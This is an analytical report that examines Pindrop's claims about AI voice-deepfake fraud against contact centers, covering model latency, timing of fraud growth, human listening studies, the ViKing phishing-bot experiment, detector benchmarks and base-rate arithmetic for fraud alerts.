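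The evidence on speed is mixed. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a pipeline took 10.1 seconds to complete a task, compared with 6.9 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and 4.3 for Google's Gemini Live 3.1. But Popoca Moran and colleagues found no clear difference between GPT-Live and the faster of their two pipelines.

People don't necessarily prefer the newer speech-to-speech design either. For Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, participants talk to two unnamed systems about errands such as booking a dentist appointment and choose the one they prefer. A pipeline from the voice company ElevenLabs ranks fifth of 21 and completed 90.5% of its tasks. These results show that a phone bot can be convincing without a speech-to-speech model, but they are from 2026, so they don't establish how good pipelines were when the rise began.

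### How quickly the models reply

Shahbuddin measures speed by time-to-first-audio, the delay between the end of the other person's speech and the start of the reply. He puts the limit at around 1.2 seconds, arguing that a shorter pause sounds like thinking and a longer one like a slow machine. He counts at least eight speech-to-speech models released in 2025 that are at or below roughly that limit. Two of them are open source, so a fraudster could run them without a provider watching for misuse.

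Benchmark data show that the models became faster. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists a time of 1.49 seconds for OpenAI's main speech model from December 2024 and 0.98 seconds for its successor from August 2025. The smaller version's time fell from 1.27 to 0.81 seconds. By December 2026, 22 of the 40 model versions with a listed time took 1.2 seconds or less, and Google's Gemini 4 Live took 0.39 seconds.

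A caller usually waits longer than these figures suggest. They are averages over 1,000 recorded reasoning questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. In a live call, the software must also decide whether the other person has finished speaking, and the sound has to travel in both directions. *VISAGENT* (2026) describes a system with a theoretical delay of 0.3 seconds and an actual delay of 1.05 seconds, including 0.8 seconds spent confirming that the user had stopped talking. *TASTE2* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's voice mode took an average of 1.37 seconds to respond over five tries on a phone in March 2026.

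Popoca Moran and colleagues measured even longer waits. Their bots typically took 1.8 to 2.1 seconds to reply, or 2.8 to 3.2 seconds when they had to query another program first. OpenAI had published a figure of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live. The test did not include the telephone network, which would have added to the delay. So bots built with well-known products could still exceed Shahbuddin's limit on a real call in late 2026, a year after he says speed stopped being a constraint.

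The limit itself has little support. Shahbuddin wrote only that there "appears to be" a threshold, and he cites no study for it. Biometric Update repeated it as a fact about how listeners generally react. Other sources put the limit elsewhere:

- **0.5 seconds.** *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a trade article, says live conversation benefits from delays shorter than this.
- **2 seconds.** Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, cite earlier research in which slower replies began to feel unnatural.
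- **4 seconds.** In their own experiment, which compared delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds, the experience became worse beyond this point. Their participants were talking to animated characters in virtual reality, so someone posing as a human on the phone may have less leeway.

Slow bots can also succeed. ViKing's average delay was more than 2.1 seconds in a quarter of its calls. Many participants complained about the lag, but 124 of the 240 still disclosed the requested information. The participants were playing a secretary and had only made-up data to protect, so real employees might have been more careful. But the refund callers in Pindrop's 2025 report kept up their scheme despite pauses of 10 to 20 seconds. Agents are used to customers who go quiet while they look for a card or an order number.

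### Whether the timing fits

Four of Shahbuddin's eight models came out in December 2025, too late to cause a rise over the whole year. Fraudsters would also have needed time to build something with them. The other four could have contributed if most of the growth came late in the year. Shahbuddin writes that the timing of the increase is more interesting than its size, but he doesn't say in which months AI fraud grew.

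Rapid growth began before any of the eight models existed. Pindrop reported a rise of more than 1,300% in deepfake fraud attempts for 2024, and in April 2025 its chief executive told Biometric Update that "the tsunami is already here". The memory argument fits these dates a little better, because the non-live share of all calls more than doubled in the last quarter of 2024. But that share had already grown more than sevenfold between the first and third quarters, before the change that Shahbuddin describes.

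If slow replies had been the last obstacle, AI fraud should have grown faster after the December releases. Pindrop's later figures suggest that its growth had instead slowed sharply by the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't rule out his explanation, since companies were also installing detectors and blocking bots. But he had written that the many releases at the end of 2025 pointed to further growth in AI's share of fraud, and the slowdown contradicts that prediction unless traditional fraud slowed even more.

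The explanation also covers only part of what Pindrop counts. Memory and quick replies matter when software runs the conversation. A replayed recording, the more common kind of non-live call in 2024, needs neither, and a person who speaks through a voice modulator or types replies into text-to-speech software can remember the conversation without the software's help. The suspected bots at the healthcare provider left no trace of text-to-speech and used the phone menu, where a pause doesn't raise suspicion.

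### Automation, stolen data and measurement

Cheap automation could have increased AI fraud even if bots had not become better at conversation. In *Pindrop Takes on AI Voice Deepfakes* (Fisher, 2026), a Pindrop executive describes bots that asked a retailer for $21 refunds across thousands of calls. The retailer's agents could approve such small amounts themselves, so they paid without asking questions. Bots that phone retailers could be part of the 1,210% rise, unlike bots that file refund requests on retailers' websites.

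Automated fraud calls could already be profitable in 2024. ViKing's attack calls cost about 39 cents each, mostly for the synthetic voice. A single $21 refund would pay for about 54 such calls, so a bot could make money even if nearly all its calls failed. The voice didn't need to be very good, either. Axios' *Deepfakes flood retailers ahead of peak holiday shopping* (2025) describes one refund bot's recorded voice as "patchy". According to Pindrop, refund bots were calling one large retailer more than 1,000 times a day. That is at least seven times the rough estimate of 70 to 140 AI frauds a day for all of Pindrop's customers at the end of 2025, so either Pindrop's fraud count omits most of those calls or the estimate is much too low. If Pindrop did count them, one retailer could account for much of the rise.

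Stolen personal data is another possible cause. The blog Frank on Fraud (2025) attributes the bots' success to their use of real customer information. Pindrop cites a survey in which nearly 60% of organizations said fraudsters used stolen data to get past security questions, but this doesn't show that the problem became worse in 2025. Because stolen data helps human callers as much as bots, a larger supply could explain why both human and AI fraud rose, but not why AI fraud rose so much faster.

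A surge in stolen data should also have raised the overall fraud rate. Pindrop's *The 23B Fraud Problem in Retail* (2025) charts that rate from January to June, apparently of 2025, for calls that reached an agent. The rate rose only 14%, from one call in 670 to one in 588, after peaking at one in 507 in April. Either the near tripling of traditional fraud came almost entirely in the second half of the year, or much of it came from Pindrop monitoring more calls. Monitoring more calls would have inflated the AI count too, and a better detector could have inflated it further.

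Of these explanations, cheap automation has the most direct support, because Pindrop's examples involve repetitive calls that needed little conversation. Changes in measurement probably also explain part of the rise. Faster models may have helped late in 2025, particularly on calls where a bot had to persuade an agent, but Pindrop has not published a case that depended on them.

### What monthly data would show

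Monthly counts for each type of voice would help separate these causes, especially if Pindrop also published the number of calls it monitored and the monthly total for live fraud.

| Cause | Synthetic voices | Replay and modulation | Live fraud | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster speech models | Steep rise, mainly in long calls with agents | Little change | Little change | Growth follows the model releases and is fastest from December 2025 |
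| Cheap automation | Rise in short, repetitive calls | Replay may rise too | May fall where bots replace people | Sudden jumps at individual companies |
| More stolen data | Rise | Rise | Rises at a similar rate | Growth follows large data breaches |
| Wider monitoring | Rise in the count, but not per call | Same | Same | Jumps when customers join or monitor more calls |
| Better detector | Rise | Rise if the update covers them | Falls as calls move to the AI count | Jumps when Pindrop updates the software |

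To test Shahbuddin's explanation, Pindrop would need to publish the length of the calls and the delay before each reply, as well as the type of voice. The type of voice alone is not enough because a bot and a person typing into text-to-speech software both produce a synthetic voice, but only the bot depends on the model's memory and speed. If long calls with replies under 1.2 seconds made up most of the growth, and were rare before the first fast models came out, he would have a strong case.

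## Telling a synthetic voice from a human one by ear

In its February report, Pindrop says that "humans catch AI only ~50% of the time" and concludes that companies can't rely on employees to notice a synthetic voice. The claim comes from *As Good as a Coin Toss* by Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), a study mostly of images and video. Pindrop misinterprets the 50% figure, but newer experiments with cloned voices broadly support its conclusion.

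### The study behind the 50% claim

Cooke and colleagues gave 1,276 people in North America a mix of real and AI-generated items to sort, in online surveys designed to feel like scrolling through a social media feed. Of the 194 items, 96 were images and only 30 were audio clips. Each audio clip lasted five or six seconds, and half of them were synthetic. Participants sorted 51.2% of all items correctly, with small differences between media:

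- **Images:** 49.4%
- **Silent video:** 50.7%
- **Audio:** 53.7%
- **Video with sound:** 54.5%

Some of the audio was in languages such as Turkish and Korean. Participants got 55.3% of the clips right when they were fluent in the language. This figure is the closest of these to a bank agent's situation.

All the synthetic items date from before 2024, so the results apply to an earlier generation of voices. *Communications of the ACM* republished *As Good as a Coin Toss* in 2025 with the same figures, so the later version is not newer evidence.

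Participants recognized only 38.8% of the items that contained AI-generated material, which is worse than Pindrop claims. Their overall score was higher, at 51.2%, because they correctly labeled 64.6% of the real items.

### Bias and the ability to discriminate

A listener who can't tell real voices from synthetic ones can score 50% in different ways. Suppose a test has 50 of each. Someone who answers "real" every time scores 50% and catches no synthetic voices. Someone who tosses a coin also scores about 50%, but catches about half of the synthetic voices and wrongly flags about half of the real ones. The two listeners differ only in bias, meaning how readily they answer "synthetic".

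To measure ability separately from bias, researchers compare how often people flag synthetic items with how often they flag real ones. In the 2024 study, participants flagged 38.8% of synthetic items and only slightly fewer real ones, 35.4%. The usual measure of this difference is d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations, and subtracts the position for real items from the one for synthetic items. A d′ of zero means no ability to discriminate, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% accuracy for an unbiased listener. The study's rates give a d′ of about 0.09.

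Training that warns listeners about deepfakes can change their bias without improving their ability to tell synthetic voices from human ones. An agent who has just heard such a warning may flag more synthetic voices only because they are flagging more callers of every kind.

### Tests with newer voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs software to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which is well above chance but means they missed about four in ten clones.

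Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two people with similar voices for the same person, so the clones reproduced something specific to each speaker. But the listeners didn't know the speakers, so the result doesn't show how well a clone would fool a relative or close colleague.

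*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) also used ElevenLabs, and compared clones with generic AI voices that don't copy a specific person. Fifty British listeners judged each kind against the same 40 human recordings. They could often tell the generic voices from the human ones but could barely tell the clones apart from them.

| Test | AI items caught | Real items wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
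|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed media from before 2024 | 38.8% | 35.4% | 51.2% |
| Clones of 220 Americans | 60.8% | 32.6% | 64.1% |
| Clones of 40 speakers | 42% | 38% | 52% |
| Generic AI voices | 59% | 19% | 70% |

The two sets of clones may have produced such different results because the researchers prepared them differently. Lavan and colleagues gave the software about four minutes of each person's speech and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and the cloned recordings. Barrington and colleagues used only two short recordings per clone and kept more of the natural sound, which gave listeners more clues.

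The results for generic voices are less reassuring for contact centers than they first seem, because a fraudster usually needs only a plausible voice and could clone a stranger's instead. Listeners also rated the generic voices as slightly more trustworthy than the human ones, before they knew that any of the voices were artificial.

Listeners judged 81% of the human recordings to be human when the other voices were generic AI, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were clones. People who expect good fakes may therefore start to doubt real voices, which in a contact center would mean doubting honest customers.

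The tests behind these results differ too much in clips, languages and instructions to show whether human performance has steadily declined. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of voice evidence, cites earlier studies in which listeners were right 72% or 73% of the time. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), which covered more than 3,000 people, average accuracy did not exceed 60% for any type of media. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, so the synthetic voices available in late 2026 may well be harder to recognize.

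### What "below chance" would mean

Shahbuddin, the Pindrop product director, wrote in March 2026 that human detection of synthetic audio was "continuing to trend below chance-level". He gave no score, number of listeners or description of the clips.

If he meant overall accuracy in a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic voices, the claim is strange, because people who can't hear any difference score about 50%. To score reliably below that, they must hear a difference and misinterpret it, judging synthetic voices to be human more often than they judge real voices to be human, so reversing all their answers would beat chance.

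AI-generated faces can look more real than real ones. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, untrained people with ordinary face recognition scored significantly below chance for this reason. Lavan and colleagues looked for the same effect in voices and didn't find it overall, although some individual clones sounded more real than the person they copied.

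A low score can also come from the way researchers count answers. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, made 16 short clips from four scam scripts and played them to 22 people, who got 37.5% right. But participants could answer "unsure", and the researchers counted that as wrong. The published responses to each clip imply that the score would have been between 42% and 47% without those answers. The d′, which measures how well listeners told the human and AI voices apart, was about zero. This indicates that they were guessing rather than consistently mistaking one for the other. The study used two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result could also depend heavily on how those particular voices sounded.

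Third, Shahbuddin may have meant the share of synthetic clips that people caught. That share was already below 50% across all media in the 2024 study, and it depends heavily on bias. Without Pindrop's data, the "below chance" claim adds nothing reliable to the published experiments.

### How a phone call differs from a clip

Participants in these tests knew they were listening for AI, had nothing else to do and usually heard clean recordings through a computer. An agent on a call has a customer to help and other callers waiting. A traditional phone line also carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which removes some detail that might reveal a synthetic voice and makes human voices sound less natural. Agents would therefore probably miss more fakes and suspect more real callers.

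Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately, and a call usually offers both. A caller must also respond to questions and interruptions, which gives the listener evidence that a recorded clip doesn't.

The biggest difference is that few callers have synthetic voices. If 100 of every 10,000 calls involved one, close to the share of non-live calls that Pindrop recorded in 2024, an agent who performed as well as the listeners who heard the 220 Americans would catch 61 of them but wrongly suspect more than 3,200 real voices. Fewer than 2% of the suspected callers would have a synthetic voice, and some of those would be honest. Any sensible agent would therefore assume that callers are human, and would miss most of the synthetic voices.

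*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) notes that confident listeners aren't reliably more accurate, so confidence is little help in deciding which suspicions to trust. In the test with scam scripts, half of the listeners were "very confident" about some clips that most of them got wrong.

### The ViKing experiment

Pindrop also cites an experiment that did use phone calls. Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people online, at a rate of £12 an hour, to play a secretary at a fictional company called Innovatech Solutions. Each took three calls from the AI bot ViKing without knowing that the caller was software. Two calls were harmless, such as a courier asking for the company's address. In the third, the bot tried to get one of three secrets:

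- the chief executive's direct phone number, by posing as the head of a partner company
- the secretary's username and password, by posing as IT support
- the secretary's Social Security number, by posing as human resources

The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group stronger instructions than the last. The table shows how many people disclosed each secret, out of 20 per cell. The figures for individual secrets come from subtracting the failed attempts the researchers list.

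| Instructions | Phone number | Social Security number | Password | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of what is confidential | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 (38%) |
| Be careful, because phone scammers have already targeted the company | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 (33%) |

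Pindrop therefore quotes the 52% and 33% correctly. The average for all four groups was 52%, and the rate for the group with the strongest warning was 33%. But Pindrop is wrong that this group had been "explicitly warned that synthetic bots were common". The warning was about phone scams and didn't mention bots. Pindrop also leaves out the 77% rate for people who received no warning, so its readers can't see that the warnings made a large difference.

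Many people apparently disclosed a secret to the bot even though they had recognized it as AI. After the calls, the researchers told participants that the callers were AI and asked when they had noticed. About 82% said immediately or after a few exchanges. If that is accurate, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed a secret had recognized the AI fairly early. Some may have been claiming this in hindsight, or may have noticed only on a later call. Still, the answers suggest that recognizing a synthetic voice may not protect listeners who think an automated caller could be legitimate. Participants who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose.

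The disclosure rates don't predict how often real employees would fall for such a call. Participants had only made-up data to protect, and the researchers were paying them to take part in a task that involved helping callers. One participant worked for an IT company that never gave out its chief executive's direct number by phone, but disclosed the fictional one anyway. On the other hand, real employees may be busier or more afraid of offending a senior caller. The experiment shows that an automated caller can persuade people to give up information, but not whether AI made the deception more effective, because the researchers didn't test human callers.

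### What training can change

Brief practice doesn't seem to make people much better at telling AI voices from human ones. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested 30 Mandarin speakers before and after about 12 minutes of listening to voices labeled "human" or "AI". Their judgments barely improved, although brain recordings showed new differences in how they processed the two kinds of speech. The researchers hope more targeted training could turn these changes into better judgments, but haven't shown that it can.

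The participants in that trial only listened. Active practice might work better, as it did in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, where researchers pointed out flaws in the images and gave feedback after each answer. For voices, the benefit could disappear whenever a new model removes the flaws people have learned to notice.

General knowledge about AI doesn't help much either. In Cooke and colleagues' study, people who said they were very familiar with deepfakes scored 51.9%, and those unfamiliar with them scored 51.1%. Nine of the 22 people who heard the scam scripts had attended cybersecurity awareness programs, and they still misjudged an average of 9.6 of 16 clips.

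Training people in what to protect looks more promising. In the ViKing experiment, disclosure fell from 77% to 33% with instructions that didn't teach anyone to recognize a synthetic voice. Giving examples especially helped with the chief executive's phone number, which 17 of 20 people disclosed before the researchers listed direct numbers as confidential and eight of 20 disclosed afterwards. Many participants probably hadn't realized that the number was sensitive. Disclosure fell only from 38% to 33% with the last warning, a difference that could be due to chance.

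These results support Pindrop's view that training alone isn't enough, since a third of the most strongly warned group still disclosed a secret. That group took the calls soon after reading the instructions, so the warning could have less effect on an employee trained months ago.

The warnings may also work less well in a contact center. A secretary can safely refuse to give a stranger a password, and 48 of the 116 participants who didn't disclose a secret suggested an email or a transfer to a colleague instead. But a bank agent has to give customers access to their own accounts, so training agents to be cautious helps only if the bank also gives them a reliable way to verify who is calling.

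## Detecting synthetic voices with software

Pindrop proposes detection software because people are poor at recognizing synthetic voices. The best detectors now classify more than 99% of clean recordings correctly, far more than people do. They may be less accurate on customers' calls, because phone lines remove some of the evidence that a voice is synthetic and fraudsters can switch to speech engines the detector hasn't encountered in training. Even a correct detection doesn't prove fraud, because some honest callers also use synthetic voices.

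### How a detector scores a call

Most detectors work in four steps:

1. The software cuts the audio into short pieces. Many research detectors use about four seconds at a time.
2. It turns each piece into features, which are numbers that describe the sound. Older detectors often measure how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. Many newer ones use a general speech model that developers have already trained on large amounts of real speech.
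3. A classifier turns the features into a score. Developers train it on recordings labeled as human or synthetic.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold and flags the voice if the score is higher.

A detector can miss a synthetic voice or wrongly flag a human one, which is called a false positive. Lowering the threshold for flagging a voice reduces misses but increases false positives.

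Researchers often compare detectors by equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic voices missed equals the share of human voices wrongly flagged. A detector with an EER of 3% can be set to miss 3% of synthetic voices and wrongly flag 3% of human ones. Finding that threshold requires knowing which voices were synthetic, and a bank doesn't know which of its callers' voices are.

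A detector with a low EER can therefore fail completely in use. In the public challenge described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the best entry had an EER of 2.59%. But it would have accepted every synthetic voice at the threshold the organizers had fixed in advance, because its scores were on the wrong scale. Developers can correct the scale through calibration, but *WeDefense* (2026) warns that this often fails when the audio differs from the training data.

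Detection is also difficult during live calls, when a bank needs a result before the caller hangs up. Most detectors are designed for complete recordings, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026).

### Phone lines, echoes and unfamiliar voices

A traditional phone line cuts off high frequencies and carries only 8,000 sound samples a second. The standard phone codec compresses the sound by reducing each sample from 16 bits to 8, as *Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection via Pretrained Audio Embeddings* (2026) explains. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) warns that detectors trained on studio recordings rely on subtle cues that codecs distort or erase.

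In one experiment in *SONAR* (2025), lowering the sampling rate from 16,000 to 4,000 samples a second raised a detector's equal error rate from about 6% to nearly 50%, which is no better than guessing. Phone audio is sampled at a rate between those two. Further training on audio with the same narrow frequency range restored most of the accuracy, which should favor companies like Pindrop that have many phone recordings to train on.

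An unfamiliar speech engine can reduce a detector's accuracy more than a codec can. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a detector whose equal error rate stayed between 2.9% and 3.5% under most codecs and reached 4.5% under the heaviest compression. Across different speech engines and attacks, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 7.7%. Pindrop addresses this problem by adding engines to its training data, but it can add only the engines it knows about.

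Adding simulated room echo to test recordings also raised the EER of three open-source detectors by about half in *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025). Detectors do even worse when a voice is played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which detectors not trained on such recordings had EERs of 38% to 56%. A fraudster who holds a phone up to a laptop speaker would produce similar audio.

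Compression can also cause false alarms. Some new codecs rebuild speech with the same kind of software that many speech engines use. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector trained to treat traces of this software as signs of fake speech may flag a real person's voice message.

Very short speech gives a detector little audio to analyze. In one test, Reality Defender's detector rejected every clip under 1.5 seconds. A caller in a phone menu may say only "balance", and a bot that sends keypad tones gives a voice detector no speech to score.

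### What independent tests have found

ASVspoof 5 is one of the main public tests of software that detects synthetic voices. Its evaluation set for detectors has 680,774 clips, about a fifth of them real. The organizers used 16 kinds of attack that were absent from the training data and passed many clips through codecs, including several phone-quality ones. Pindrop helped sponsor the 2024 workshop, and one of its researchers co-wrote a later review of the results.

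The table combines the challenge results with tests of commercial detectors on the same evaluation data.

| Detectors | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| Two standard research detectors, 2024 | 29.1% and 36.0% |
| Best entry trained only on the supplied data, 2024 | 8.6% |
| Best entry that could use outside data, 2024 | 2.6% |
| Three commercial detectors, 2025 | 9.9% to 16.3% |
| Four commercial detectors, November 2026 | 0.4% to 0.8% |
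| Neural Defend's ARCAS 290M, November 2026 | 0.14% |

The 2025 figures are from Dowerah and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are from Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for Neural Defend. Selvarajan and colleagues report an equal error rate (EER) below 0.3% for Neural Defend's product in each of the four phone-quality conditions.

Detectors have clearly improved, but probably by less than the table suggests. Anyone can download the clips with the correct answers, so developers have had two years to study them, and the speech engines are no newer than 2024. *ASVspoof 5*, the later review by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), found that detectors performed worse when attackers altered the audio to fool them, and when newer codecs based on neural networks had compressed it.

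Deepfakes in circulation are harder to detect than those in older tests. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio, mostly from posts that users had flagged as possible fakes. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real clip. The AUC of open-source detectors was 48% lower than in older tests, and little better than chance.

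The researchers also tested eight commercial audio detectors, the best of which was right 89% of the time. Pindrop was one of seven companies that supplied detectors of various kinds, but contracts required the researchers to keep each company's results anonymous. Users tended to submit clips that people found hard to judge, which made the test harder than average. But when no source could settle whether a clip was fake, the researchers labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed, which favored commercial detectors.

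Academic detectors did even worse on a newer collection. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 24,529 speech segments of public figures, in 14 languages, from seven social media platforms. Eleven detectors had EERs of 40% to 50%. One of them had an EER of 0.15% on an older ASVspoof test but 49.4% on this collection. Training the same design on more varied data lowered this to 27.7%. The recordings aren't phone calls, but the results show that a good score on one dataset can be a poor guide to performance on another.

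### Pindrop's result and the vendors' claims

Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, runs a test that includes Pindrop by name. The test uses 4,524 short English clips, half real and half from about 25 recent speech engines, and Podonos keeps the answers private. Pindrop came fourth of 16 systems in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, published in June 2026. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that by October Pindrop was 13th of 28 with the same score. The table shows some of the October results.

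| Detector | Accuracy | Human voices wrongly flagged | Synthetic voices missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Hiya | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Pindrop | 95.1% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Corsound AI | 87.8% | 1.0% | 23.1% |
| Reality Defender | 71.3% | 53.7% | 3.6% |

A contact center with Corsound AI's error rates would accept almost a quarter of synthetic voices as human, while one with Reality Defender's would flag more than half of its human callers as synthetic. The figures for these two detectors, and for Hiya's, exclude clips that the detector rejected.

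The ranking is useful but not conclusive. Most vendors ran their own detectors and sent Podonos the answers. The real clips come from three well-known public collections, so a vendor could in principle look them up, or could have trained its detector on them. Vendors can also see their results before deciding whether to publish. Podonos has a business connection with at least one vendor it ranked. Its website describes how Resemble AI, the leader in its first two rankings, used its services.

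Podonos has prepared phone-quality versions of all the clips but had published no results for them by the end of October, which is the biggest gap for contact centers. Pindrop specializes in phone calls, so it might do better on those versions than on the original clips. Pindrop's unchanged score suggests that the October table doesn't reflect any improvements since June.

In 2024, Pindrop's chief product officer, Rahul Sood, claimed a 99% detection rate with under 1% false positives, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy detecting synthetic voice fraud*. He added that "very few deepfake frauds, if any, will get through". In the later test on Podonos' clips, Pindrop detected 96.3% of the synthetic voices and wrongly flagged more than 6% of the human ones. This result shows that Sood's figures don't hold for every kind of recording, but it doesn't prove his claim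 false, because the two tests used different audio.

Claims of around 99% are normal in this industry. In its first release, Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* complained that every vendor published such a figure from a test set and threshold of its own choosing. Public rankings produce competing claims as well:

- In February 2026, Hiya (2026) said it ranked first for average results on Speech DF Arena, a public leaderboard that covers 14 datasets.
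- By 19 August, Modulate's *Deepfake Detection* (2026) claimed first place on the same leaderboard, with an average EER of 1.1%.
- On a separate 2025 leaderboard, DFBench (2025) put Resemble AI first with 96.7% accuracy, although it wrongly flagged 5.6% of real clips.

All three could be true, and none tells a bank how often the software would flag its customers.

### How many alerts would be right

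Fraud is rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. According to Biometric Update, Pindrop says its fraud product, Protect, catches 80% of fraud with under 0.5% false positives. The table applies those rates to a million calls, using the upper limit of 0.5% for false positives.

| | All Pindrop customers | Retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate in 2024 | 1 in 599 calls | 1 in 127 calls |
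| Fraudulent calls per million | 1,670 | 7,870 |
| Frauds caught | 1,340 | 6,300 |
| Frauds missed | 330 | 1,570 |
| Honest calls flagged | 5,000 | 4,960 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 21% | 56% |

At the general fraud rate, about four in five alerts would be for honest callers. At a retailer, where fraud is more common, more than half of the same software's alerts would be correct.

An alert that is right 21% of the time is still valuable because a flagged call would be more than 100 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average call. Checking flagged calls more carefully makes sense, but blocking every flagged caller would be a mistake. If each false alert took an agent five minutes to resolve, 5,000 of them would take more than 400 hours.

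The result depends heavily on how far below 0.5% the true rate is. If it were 0.1%, there would be only about 1,000 false alerts, and 57% of all alerts would be correct. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because a company can count only the frauds it eventually discovers.

Protect scores the risk of any kind of fraud, and the voice is only one of the signals it uses, so these figures don't measure deepfake detection. Protect can catch a human impostor and can give a low risk score to an honest caller with a synthetic voice.

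The same calculation for synthetic speech alone is less favorable. Pindrop put synthetic voices at 0.33% of calls in the last quarter of 2024, or 3,300 in a million. A detector with Pindrop's error rates from the Podonos test would find about 3,180 of them and wrongly flag about 61,800 human callers, so only 5% of its alerts would be right. Pindrop presumably uses a stricter threshold for contact centers. If that cut false positives to 0.5% without missing more synthetic voices, 39% of alerts would be right. A bank should therefore ask for both error rates at the threshold it would use.

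### Synthetic voices that aren't fraud

Perfect detection would not solve this problem, because an honest caller may use a synthetic voice. Pindrop acknowledged in 2024 that a deepfake "by itself, may not be an indicator of fraud". Its figures for that year imply that very few non-live calls were confirmed as fraud.

Legitimate calls with synthetic voices include those from people with speech disabilities, people using translation software and clinics' AI agents. Customers may also use AI agents to cancel a subscription or chase a refund. Blocking all of these calls would shut out some disabled customers and delay routine business.

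Companies expect many more AI agents to call them, but evidence of how many already do is poor. Hiya says that one in four calls it reviews contains AI-generated audio. That is far above Pindrop's 0.33%, but it covers only the calls Hiya reviewed and doesn't separate scams from legitimate uses. It also doesn't show how many AI agents phone banks or insurers on behalf of customers.

The forecasts are also imprecise. In 2025 Pindrop cited Gartner's prediction that five billion connected products would be able to act as customers by 2026. Gartner also expected more than half of these "machine customers" to operate autonomously by 2029, up from less than 10% in 2024. The predictions cover devices that could order their own supplies, and most of those devices would have no reason to make phone calls.

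Even modest growth in legitimate AI callers would make an alert weaker evidence of fraud. If they made one call in 20, a perfect detector of synthetic voices would correctly flag 50,000 harmless calls in every million, ten times the number of false alerts in the example for Protect. In *The agentic caller always rings at scale*, McConvey (2026) reports Reality Defender's warning that AI callers can resemble legitimate customers, use up support capacity and distort fraud figures.

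Vendors have begun to treat AI agents as a separate category. In *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, McConvey (2026) reported in October that Pindrop, Netarx and Onecom were adding continuous detection of both fraud and agents. Recognizing an agent could help a company route it to a suitable queue, but the company would still have to check that the customer had authorized it.

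### Video meetings

Detectors in video meetings can analyze the face as well as the voice, but the evidence for video is weaker. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which included 45 hours of video, the AUC of open-source video detectors fell by half compared with older tests. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The same paper cites a test in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. A bad internet connection could have the same effect because it also lowers picture quality.

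Synthetic voices may be easier to detect in online meetings than on the phone, since meeting software usually transmits a wider range of frequencies. Neural Defend reports an equal error rate of 0.14% for its detector on clips compressed with Opus, a codec that Zoom and WhatsApp use. The clips were audiobook recordings and synthetic versions of them, so the test left out much of what happens in a meeting, such as people talking over each other.

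Speed also matters during a meeting. When Podonos tested Reality Defender's detector over the internet, it took about 1.5 seconds to process each second of audio, so it would have fallen steadily behind. Pindrop measured its own detector at less than a tenth of a second.

None of these tests involved a live meeting with a deepfake participant, so they don't show how often a detector would interrupt a genuine meeting, or whether it would warn an employee before the scammers asked for money. A detector also has to be running in the meeting. In the Hong Kong case, the scammers sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message, where a meeting detector would not have helped.

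### Whether detection is "the missing layer"

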